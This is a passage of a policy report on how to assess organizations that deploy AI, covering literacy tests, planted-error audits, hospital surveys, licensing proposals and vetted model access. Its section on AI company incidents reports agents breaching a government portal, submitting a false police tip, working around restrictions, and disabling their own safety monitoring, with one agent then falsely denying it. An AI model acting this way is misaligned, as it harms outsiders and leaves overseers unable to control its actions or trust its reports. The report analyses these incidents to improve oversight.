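In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) gave a general test of AI competence to people in a US Navy robotics program before and after lessons on using AI. In a typical question, they had to pick the false statement out of four about generative AI. After the lessons, the trainees did much better on quizzes about the material, but their scores on the general test didn't rise significantly. The researchers then held a competition with practical tasks. It included multiple-choice questions about realistic situations, such as why vague maintenance reports might be of little use for training a model to predict landing-gear failures.

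Ten people completed everything. The figures below are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Practical task | Correlation with general AI-literacy test | Correlation with scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explain their choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Collect and organize images for training a model | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Select and label images, then train a model to detect objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |

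Bogart and colleagues conclude that scenario questions are the better measure. They may be right, but a sample of ten people is too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the one for 0.24 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. The tasks also didn't measure whether people notice when an AI system gives them a wrong answer, which is the skill a reviewer needs most.

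The study also found that general tests go out of date. A question in an earlier version assumed people could recognize an AI by making ironic remarks it wouldn't understand. A regulator who relied on such a test would have to keep rewriting it, and couldn't easily compare scores from one year to the next.

Asking staff to rate their own AI skills is probably a worse way to judge their competence. In a small class described in *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), students who rated themselves higher tended to do worse on a short test (a correlation of −0.39), although this could easily be due to chance.

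*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training about one fault of language models, their tendency to agree with the user. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and gave a final answer. When people started with wrong items, the model tended to repeat them. All participants then watched a video about the tendency to agree. After that, 32 learned specific ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question, while the other 28 learned general tips for writing prompts.

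The specific training made the model less likely to copy people's wrong items in exactly the same position. It didn't significantly reduce how often the model repeated those items, and the final answers were no more accurate. Everyone had received some training, so the study can't show what the first video achieved. With 60 people, it could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, the study shows that people can learn to question a model differently without getting better answers.

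None of these studies shows that an AI-literacy score predicts how many of an AI system's errors someone will catch. Rules such as the AI-literacy duty in the EU's AI Act may be worthwhile for other reasons, but a regulator has little basis for using a literacy score to decide who may deploy one of these systems.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

A better audit would resemble the experiments. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians in simulations where some AI recommendations are deliberately wrong. An auditor could do the same during ordinary work:

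1. Collect errors that the system has really made, especially ones that could hurt someone, and use the same set at every deployer.
2. Mix them with many more correct outputs. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), half of the suggestions that students received about their research proposals were flawed, but staff who meet that many errors would soon stop trusting anything.
3. Insert them on ordinary shifts, including nights, without telling staff when.
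4. Record whether staff caught each error, how long they took, and how often they rejected a correct output. Someone who rejects everything will catch every error.
5. Have a second person ready to remove any error that staff miss, before it affects a patient.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* also suggests recording the clinician's own judgment before the AI's result appears. An auditor could then see when the AI led the clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one. But people who have to commit to an answer first may think harder than usual, so an auditor measuring ordinary work should use this method only where it is already routine.

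The auditor needs to plant more errors than one might expect. Suppose one nurse catches 60% of errors and another catches 80%, and the auditor passes anyone who catches more than 70% of the planted ones.

| Errors planted | Catches needed to pass | Chance the 60% catcher passes | Chance the 80% catcher fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 22% | 49% |
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 32% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 40 | 29 | 7% | 9% |

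The better nurse would fail about half the time if tested on three errors, the number that the physicians in Pakistan faced. The auditor needs about 40 errors to be right more than nine times out of ten. If one output in 50 is a planted error and a nurse reviews 20 outputs per shift, it would take 100 shifts for the nurse to review 40 errors.

A regulator assessing a deployer doesn't need to grade each nurse. The auditor could plant one error for each of 40 nurses, over two or three shifts, and estimate the hospital's average about as accurately. Larger differences also take fewer errors to detect. In the earlier example of the two clinics sending medication letters, reviewers at one caught 90% of the dangerous mistakes and reviewers at the other caught half. With ten planted errors and a pass mark of eight, the better clinic would fail about 7% of the time and the worse one would pass about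 5% of the time.

Like fake phishing emails, planted errors can mislead. If they are much easier to spot than real errors, every hospital will look safe. Staff may also be more alert when they know that audits happen, though more than half of the San Diego employees clicked at least once despite knowing about the fake emails. The most important check is whether hospitals with higher catch rates later harm fewer patients. None of the experiments described here tracked that outcome.

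### Skill, time and authority

Individual skill may matter less than the conditions in which people work. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that time pressure can make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. In the English sepsis study, staff responded well to alerts at the two trusts with a 24-hour emergency team.

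The conditions reviewers work under could matter more than their skill. Suppose reviewers at one hospital catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they check but have time to check only half, so they catch 40% of all errors. Reviewers at a second hospital catch only 60% but check every output. Even if senior doctors wrongly overrule them on a quarter of the errors they catch, the second hospital still stops 45% of all errors.

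Giving staff time and the authority to overrule the AI isn't sufficient either. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the AI, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. The way a system presents its answers may also matter, and a deployer can change that more quickly than it can hire experienced staff. In a puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people overcame 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers when it gave a written explanation and 37.5% when it showed a probability instead, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

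An auditor can measure the combined effect of staff skill, workload and authority by planting errors in ordinary work and following each one until someone stops it, rather than checking only whether the first reviewer noticed. To find out what to fix, the auditor could give the same staff similar errors in a quiet room with plenty of time. If they catch 80% there and 50% on the ward, the hospital should look at workload and authority before it pays for another training course.

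## Surveys and incident reports from organizations that use AI

Planting errors in live work takes time and requires the deployer's cooperation. The readiness frameworks designed for AI deployers are easier to apply because a team can answer most of their questions from documents and its own judgment.

### Two readiness frameworks

Legara and colleagues, who all work at a research center in the Philippine education department, call their framework Institutional Alignment Readiness. It has five parts:

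| Part | What the assessor looks for | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | A route to approval, someone with authority to say no, trained operators, a launch date that suits the school year | A working system waits for approvals or misses its launch date |
| Data | Data that represent the people the system will serve, and permission to share them | The model looks promising, but the team can't get the data to extend it |
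| Human oversight | Qualified reviewers who can override the system, and somewhere to refer people it flags | Review becomes a formality, and harmful outputs reach people |
| Money | A budget for upkeep and retraining after the pilot | The system can't continue once the project money ends |
| Law | A legal basis for using the data, consent, and a way to challenge decisions | Someone delays or suspends the deployment |

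Four of the five failures leave a project stalled or out of money. Only the oversight row describes harm to people, although a system that nobody can afford to retrain could become dangerous too. A good result would therefore mainly be evidence that the system will launch and stay in use.

Some of the five parts depend on others. In the project that measured children from photographs, the team had to settle the legal basis for sharing data before it could collect any from a representative set of schools. In the reading project, rules on consent and data retention determined which staff could see a child's risk score, and so who could act on it. Legara and colleagues recommend a stage of deployment instead of adding up points, and this dependence is a good reason to do so. They want technical leads, compliance experts, frontline operators and an outside reviewer to make the assessment before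 a pilot and revisit it at each later stage.

Their claim that each of the five conditions is "independently necessary" has less support. They derived the conditions by asking what would block these same two projects, so the projects were bound to fit them.

Jhpiego, a health nonprofit affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, prefers a single number. In Jhpiego's *The Deployable AI Index*, assessors rate most factors from 1 to 5 and convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 3 becomes 0.5. They then calculate:

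index = readiness × safety × economics ÷ friction

- Readiness is the fourth root of purpose × people × process × performance, so one very low rating pulls down the rest.
- Safety is the lower of two ratings, one for security and privacy and one for reliability. If either is below a minimum, the whole index is zero.
- Economics falls as the system becomes less affordable and its funding less secure.
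- Friction runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the amount of training, redesign and technical integration.

On Jhpiego's scale, a score of 0.25 means that a hospital is ready for a small pilot, 0.5 for a limited rollout and 0.75 for full use. Jhpiego's main example is a rural hospital that wants AI to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Its score is 0.515 × 0.50 × 0.125 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.018. Jhpiego calls the hospital ready for a pilot, though that is less than a tenth of the required 0.25. Earlier in the document, what seems to be the same hospital gets 2.2 for process, and Jhpiego blocks the deployment because a pilot needs at least 2.5. In the main example the process rating is 2, and the pilot goes ahead.

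Under the formula, funding can also affect the score as much as safety does. The tuberculosis project's score would double if it replaced its three-year grant with a permanent budget line, or if both its safety ratings rose from 3 to a perfect 5. A donor deciding what to fund may want such a measure, but a regulator trying to prevent harm would need to see the safety ratings separately.

A site test is probably the most useful item for that regulator. For the performance rating, Jhpiego suggests testing the system on at least 100 local cases. In the example, the software caught 88% of tuberculosis cases in a pilot with 200 patients, just above the required 85%. Even 200 patients may be too few. If 50 of them had tuberculosis, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 94%, so the true figure could easily be below 85%.

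Neither framework has evidence that its assessments predict what happens later. Jhpiego describes its index as "pending empirical validation" and leaves for future research whether scores predict successful deployment. That research could settle the safety question only if it measured harm as well as whether the system stayed in use.

### How many hospitals check their AI

In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% checked them for bias. Nong and colleagues published these widely repeated figures in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to MedTech Dive, the percentages describe the 1,696 hospitals in the study that used such models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) wrongly applies them to 2,425 hospitals "using predictive models". That number includes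 every hospital that answered the question about use, according to ASTP/ONC, the US government's health technology office.

The 61% probably leaves out hospitals that check only a few of their models. ASTP/ONC separates the two groups, and its 2023 figures for "all or most" models are almost the same as those in the study:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
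| Checked accuracy of some or a few | 17% | 11% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that checked the accuracy of at least one model rose only from 80% to 82%. The improvement came from hospitals that already checked some of their models and began checking more.

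In 2024, another 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked their models' accuracy, which leaves only about 3% that said nobody had. The survey goes to the chief executive, who is supposed to pass it to whoever knows most about the hospital's health technology. Using the same surveys, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Part of that jump may come from a few big chains giving the same answer for all their hospitals. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who developed its sepsis alarm will struggle to find out about a fault in it, and an assessor could easily ask who the developer is.

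The answers may also be too favorable. Nong and colleagues warned that enthusiasm for AI and worry about bias could have led hospitals to overstate their checks. Only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024, and those that didn't were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers adjust for these differences, but they can't adjust for hospitals that didn't reply because they had no checks to report.

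Hospitals with fewer resources seem to check their models less. In the 2024 data, ASTP/ONC found that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to report local checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023 checks were more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. The study it covers also found that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use the models at all. Some poorer hospitals therefore avoid the risks of an unchecked model but also miss any benefit of using one.

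Bielick and colleagues ask whether hospitals that can't afford to evaluate AI safely should deploy it. They also want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local testing, and similar hospitals to pool their data. Those steps would probably help more than a strict gate, which would prevent many small and rural hospitals from using AI.

The 2025 survey shows how quickly use is growing. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces text such as visit notes. Use of generative AI tools built into the hospital's record system nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. They describe the 77% as more than double the previous year's figure, but the 2024 figure covered only these built-in tools.

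Their analysis covers adoption, so it doesn't update the figures on checking. The questionnaire, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), included questions about what share of generative tools the hospital had checked and who was accountable for evaluating AI. Its AI section had no question about whether any of these tools had harmed a patient or caused an incident.

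Researchers could fill part of that gap by matching each hospital's survey answers with its patients' outcomes. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals whether they routinely use a sepsis alarm, and researchers can buy the survey data. Among hospitals that use one, they could compare how sepsis deaths changed after the alarm went live at those that monitor their models and at those that don't. The result would still depend on honest survey answers, but it would measure harm without relying on hospitals to report their own AI incidents.

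### When careful organizations look worse

Industry surveys cover both governance and failures but rarely connect the two. In *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, Pennic (2026) writes that 93% of health systems deploy AI and fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. Advisory Board (2025) describes a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, 70% of whom had seen at least one AI pilot fail. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its technology quality or safety budget on AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. The published summary doesn't show whether the bigger spenders had fewer failures.

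Comparing organizations by whether they have had a failed AI pilot could mislead, because large organizations run more pilots. Suppose every pilot has an independent 20% chance of failing. A hospital that runs one pilot has a 20% chance of seeing a failure, while one that runs five has a 67% chance of seeing at least one. The second hospital would look worse even though its pilots are just as good. Canceling a weak pilot may also be a sign of good governance.

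How soon a deployer adopts AI can distort the comparison in the other direction. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* grouped hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 by how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) they ran on most or all of those models.

| Checks made on most or all models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
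|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Most of the hospitals that made one or two checks had already started using generative AI, while those that made all three were as likely to be waiting as to have started. If researchers had counted generative AI incidents per hospital that year, the hospitals that made all three checks might have had fewer simply because a smaller share of them were using the tools. To correct for this, researchers would need to count incidents per use.

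Reporting creates the most serious problem, because a deployer can report only what it notices. The figures below are invented:

| | Careful deployer | Careless deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful AI errors in a year | 10 | 30 |
| Share that staff notice | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those that they report | 100% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 8 | 3 |

The careless deployer causes three times as much harm but files fewer than half as many reports. A researcher who measured harm by counting reports would conclude that good governance makes AI more dangerous. The error in the breach data had a different cause, which was that some firms bought protection because they had been attacked, but both errors distort the ranking in the same direction.

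ECRI, a US patient-safety organization, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network should help hospitals learn from one another's mistakes. But a regulator shouldn't rank hospitals by their number of reports unless every hospital looks equally hard for errors. Planted errors and death records are better for ranking, because neither depends on the hospital noticing a problem.

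### Incidents at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models also use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, in their daily work. These companies have more technical skill than almost any other deployer, and they would rank near the top of a readiness index based on expertise, money and secure systems. They still had a series of incidents in 2026.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those months' records more thoroughly. Comparing OpenAI with other deployers would also require knowing how many tasks its agents performed. A company that runs 10 million tasks and fails on one in a million has 10 incidents, while a bank that runs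 10,000 tasks and fails on one in 10,000 has only one, even though its failure rate is 100 times higher.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September, two to four months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A regulator would want to know how long OpenAI took to discover the breach and how long it then took to tell Australia. Slow discovery would point to weak monitoring, while a delay in telling Australia would point to poor procedures or reluctance to disclose.

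Anthropic also reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

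On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

| Incident | Delay before outsiders knew | What an assessor could have checked beforehand |
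|---|---|---|
| Breach of the Medicare portal | Two to four months | Which outside systems agents can reach, and who must warn the owner if one breaks in |
| False tip to the police | About two months | Whether an agent can submit a form on a real website without approval |
| Agents weaken their monitoring | Not stated, though OpenAI called the cases recent | Whether an agent has permission to change the software that monitors it |

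An assessor could have made each of these checks without predicting what the model would do. For the third check, the assessor could log in with the agent's permissions and try to switch off the monitoring on a copy of the system. If that works, the company has a weakness, regardless of why a future agent might exploit it. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which also shows that the deployer controlled some of the risk.

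However, these checks are easy to list in hindsight, and the two readiness frameworks might well have left them out. Legara and colleagues ask about records for auditors and the authority to override a system. Jhpiego asks for a tested plan for handling incidents and for automatic alerts within 15 minutes of a failure. An AI company could have all of these and still miss a false police tip submitted through a web form, because a properly completed form doesn't look like a system failure. Both frameworks use examples in which software advises staff, so they barely cover what an agent might do to someone outside the organization.

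The incidents show that technical skill isn't enough to make a deployer safe, and that a gate for agents should measure how quickly a deployer finds and reports what its agents have done. An assessor could test this by having an agent take a harmless but forbidden action on a dummy website, then timing how long the company takes to notice and to warn the site's supposed owner. The incidents don't show that the companies were to blame rather than the models. In most of Anthropic's cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and another deployer using the same model would inherit that tendency. Both companies also develop the models they deploy, so no other organization runs the same agents in the same way for comparison.

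### Ratings of AI companies

On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

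This example shows what an assessment of the organization can add. METR's reasoning implies that the "low risk" conclusion might not hold once the models become more capable, so a reader who saw only the conclusion might trust the company's next model too readily. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rating based only on published documents would have been too generous about the monitoring.

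The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, rates companies mostly in that way. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. Anthropic and OpenAI had the incidents described above about half a year later.

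This doesn't show that a high grade predicts more harm, because Anthropic and OpenAI run agents on a large scale and published accounts of what went wrong. The index also gives credit for sharing information, so disclosing incidents can raise a company's grade while making its record look worse. To test the ratings, researchers would need to count incidents the same way at every company, including those that publish nothing, and divide by the amount of agent use.

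Even then, eight companies would be too few to show whether better grades go with fewer incidents. If the true correlation were −0.5, which is fairly strong, a study of eight companies would find a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 29 companies to have an 80% chance of finding one, and far fewer than that build frontier models. The companies also hire one another's staff and copy one another's safety policies, so they provide less information than eight unrelated companies would.

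A much better test would compare an AI company's business customers, since thousands of them may run the same model. The company can also see some failures in its own logs without waiting for customers to report them. It could score a random sample of customers on who reviews the agents' work, what the agents can access and how fast staff notice a forbidden action. A year later, outside researchers could compare the scores with incidents per million tasks among customers using the model for similar work.

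## Proposals to license or vet those who deploy frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI already vet customers before giving them the least restricted access to their most capable models. These checks apply to the deployer, but most proposals for a legal license would apply to the developer, even when they use the word "deployment".

### Licenses for models and developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), an early and much-cited proposal, called for safety standards for the most capable models, registration of the companies that build them, and possibly government licenses for developers to release such models widely and perhaps to train them. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a possible system of three licenses. Microsoft would need one for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A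 hospital that bought the finished model would not need a license. The conditions Smith suggests, such as protecting the model from theft and repeatedly testing it for dangerous abilities, also apply to the developer.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) comes closer to assessing organizations. It proposes regulating any company that spends enough on AI research, whatever models it builds, because rules based on training compute can miss capable models. A 2024 California bill would have covered models that took more than a set amount of computing to train. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many larger ones and almost certainly fell below the bill's limit. Regulating companies could also let regulators examine practices that no model test reveals,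 such as how a company watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems.

This is a good argument about which companies to cover, but it isn't evidence that assessing them would predict harm. It also applies poorly to deployers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US firms at the frontier, whereas thousands of organizations may use one firm's model. They oppose relying on rules about how people use AI, partly because compliance costs would discourage organizations from adopting it.

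The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, follows the same approach. Its definition of "deploy" is to make a model available to someone else, so a bank that uses OpenAI's model to answer customers isn't deploying anything. The bill has three main layers:

- Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years must register. They state who they are, who owns them and whom to contact, and pay a fee. They don't have to show that they are competent.
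- The same developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow it.
- Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also hire a government-licensed verifier, which judges whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough. It reports at least every six months.

The bill requires only verifiers to have a license. This arrangement resembles the pollution audits in Gujarat in some ways. The government can order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings, and a verifier can lose its license if a model it approved proves inadequately protected. But the developer hires its own verifier, as polluting plants did before the experiment in Gujarat. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.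 If such incidents stay rare, the government will have few chances to learn which verifiers are good.

The bill also covers catastrophic risks from developers' use of their own models, so the verifier could examine whether an agent can switch off the software that monitors it. The bill would not cover a hospital that ignores its sepsis alerts.

One emergency power could affect other deployers indirectly. If the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk, an emergency order can restrict a model's use by particular kinds of people, or allow it only with specified security measures. The government could in effect tell a developer which customers to serve. But it would be setting the criteria for access during a crisis, with little time to find out whether they worked.

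### Licenses and checks for users

A few advocates would instead license individual users, with an "AI driver's license" earned through a short online course and an exam. The name is misleading because a real driver's license requires a road test, while the AI version mostly keeps the written part. Physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors, and a shorter course for the general public is unlikely to work better. Licensing every user would also be hard to enforce, since a licensed user could pass answers to an unlicensed colleague.

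*Know Your Scientist* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, that developers of AI tools for biology verify who their users are and monitor what they do. Developers can't reliably block dangerous requests by inspecting them, because it is hard to predict what a biological design will do. Rules against money laundering place similar duties on banks, which must check a customer's identity and refuse anyone under sanctions before opening an account.

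The rules for banks are better evidence that identity checks are workable on a large scale than that they stop determined criminals. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The seizure rate doesn't measure how many criminals the checks deterred, however, and an AI company could examine each applicant more closely than a bank can, because far fewer people design proteins than open bank accounts.

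### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of customers

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organizations can get Mythos, which has fewer of these safeguards. OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, has two tiers called Blue and Red.

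The safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. The decision on a Red application therefore determines whether the customer gets a tool that will attempt almost any such request.

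| Program | Identity | Purpose | Competence and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Photo ID, plus registration details for organizations | Description of the security work | Organization states that it uses multifactor login and replaces access keys weekly |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only | Authorized attacks on systems, to find weaknesses | Evidence of the team's skill or standing, plus stricter controls |
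| OpenAI, Daybreak | Identity and trust checks | Defensive work the applicant wants to do | OpenAI may ask about the applicant's cybersecurity capabilities |
| OpenAI, biology research | Identity, employer and authority to apply | Research that fits the institution's mission | Organization states that it has controls against misuse by insiders |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Government ID and business details | Research with a clear public benefit | Governance, a named person in charge of safety, and limits on who gets access |

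All five programs check identity and purpose. Only the cybersecurity programs check technical skill in much depth, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the most detail. A small security-testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, have at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. A company's own testing team can submit certificates, public research or a redacted test report.

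The OSCP, one of the certificates Anthropic accepts, is better evidence than a training record because candidates have nearly 24 hours to break into a set of practice machines. But the exam tests whether someone can hack, and a deployer of an AI agent also needs people who notice when the agent attacks the wrong system. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in this tier, and its published requirements don't include a certificate for each of them.

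An in-house team must also prove that its company has a security program. It can submit an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, though Delve allegedly fabricated evidence for both standards. Or it can show that the company has paid outsiders for at least 12 months to report flaws in its systems, which is probably harder to fake because strangers are testing those systems all year.

Applicants for Red Team Access must state that they run background checks, use devices the organization controls, and limit which outside systems their network can contact. The network limits are directly relevant to the incidents of 2026, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached websites they should not have. Anthropic mostly accepts the applicant's word, which is a weakness because defense contractors, hospitals and companies seeking insurance have all had reasons to give overly favorable answers on similar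 forms.

Anthropic enforces a few requirements through software instead. Administrators in its developer console must put approved staff in a separate workspace, which stays inactive until its settings meet the rules. If the organization exceeds its limit on users in the higher tiers, every workspace loses access. OpenAI similarly verifies an organization's security setup before turning on GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cybersecurity model. Checks like these work every day and don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they cover only settings the developer can see, so they can't show whether a person is reading the agent's work overnight.

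The biology forms rely more on promises. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has applicants confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, basic controls against insiders, and someone who oversees the program. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, but a customer with poor monitoring may never suspect any. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the more specialized biology model GPT-Rosalind, sets out similar principles and adds that organizations should give access only to people with an approved need and remove it promptly. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's program for biologists was still invitation-only in September and that Anthropic had described its vetting only in general terms.

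The main purpose of these programs is to keep hackers and would-be bioterrorists away from the models. For that, identity and purpose matter more than skill, so it would be unfair to fault the programs for not auditing competence. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse and are one safeguard among several. Both companies also monitor customers after approval. Anthropic normally stores Mythos customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for abuse.

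OpenAI warns that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak customers to run agents in isolated environments, test the boundaries of those environments regularly, and add human oversight for riskier work, but it does not make these practices a condition of entry. An assessor would most want to test them, because even a skilled and honest security firm could let an agent escape from a badly built test environment.

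Fast review limits how much reviewers can test. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. This short wait helps honest applicants who forgot a document, but it also lets others learn quickly which answers work. By comparison, a hospital that runs out of time on the Leapfrog test must wait 120 days to try again.

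### What the EU asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act is the main law that puts duties on deployers across many industries. Most of these duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and some medical software. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the system's records for at least six months. If the company controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also have people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee the system.

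This last duty covers most of the things that mattered in the studies of sepsis alarms and wrong AI advice. Under the Act, the company decides whether its own staff are competent enough, and it doesn't have to prove this to anyone before it starts. A regulator can investigate later, probably after someone complains.

Some deployers must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit, and companies that price life or health insurance. A bank, for example, would describe whom its system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It then notifies the regulator of the results but doesn't need to wait for approval, so a careless bank can start using the system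 once it has written a fluent assessment.

The clearest exception is the police, who normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition to search for someone in a public place. They must also have completed a rights assessment. These requirements are a gate, but they mostly concern whether the search is necessary and proportionate. A judge could approve a search by officers who don't know how often the software misidentifies people.

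Since February 2025, organizations of every kind have had a separate duty to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI are sufficiently AI-literate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping this duty and having governments encourage AI literacy instead. Neither version requires anyone to pass a test before using a system. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendments that followed the Commission's proposal postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. There is no record yet of whether the high-risk duties reduce harm.

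The delay gives researchers a chance to measure error rates and complaints at several hundred employers now, while the duties are still voluntary, and again in 2028. Because the duties begin across the EU at the same time, researchers would need a comparison group, perhaps employers outside the EU that use the same hiring software.

### How aviation divides the approvals

Aviation regulators approve the product, the organization and the individual separately. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the following:

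1. It certifies the design of an aircraft type, and checks that each aircraft conforms to the design and is safe to fly.
2. It certifies the airline. Inspectors review its manuals, maintenance and training, then watch it operate. The airline normally has to fly at least 50 hours of test flights with each type of aircraft for each kind of operation before it can carry paying passengers.
3. It licenses the pilot. Pilots of large aircraft need a separate qualification for each type, and airline pilots must keep showing in a simulator that they can handle emergencies such as an engine failure.

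None of these approvals can replace another. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft operated by different airlines crashed, killing 346 people, after flawed flight-control software pushed their noses down. Better checks on the airlines wouldn't have fixed the software, and regulators grounded the whole type. When the operator is at fault, regulators can ground one airline and let others fly the same aircraft. The EU, for instance, bans many airlines from its airspace, often because it doesn't trust the national authority that certified them.

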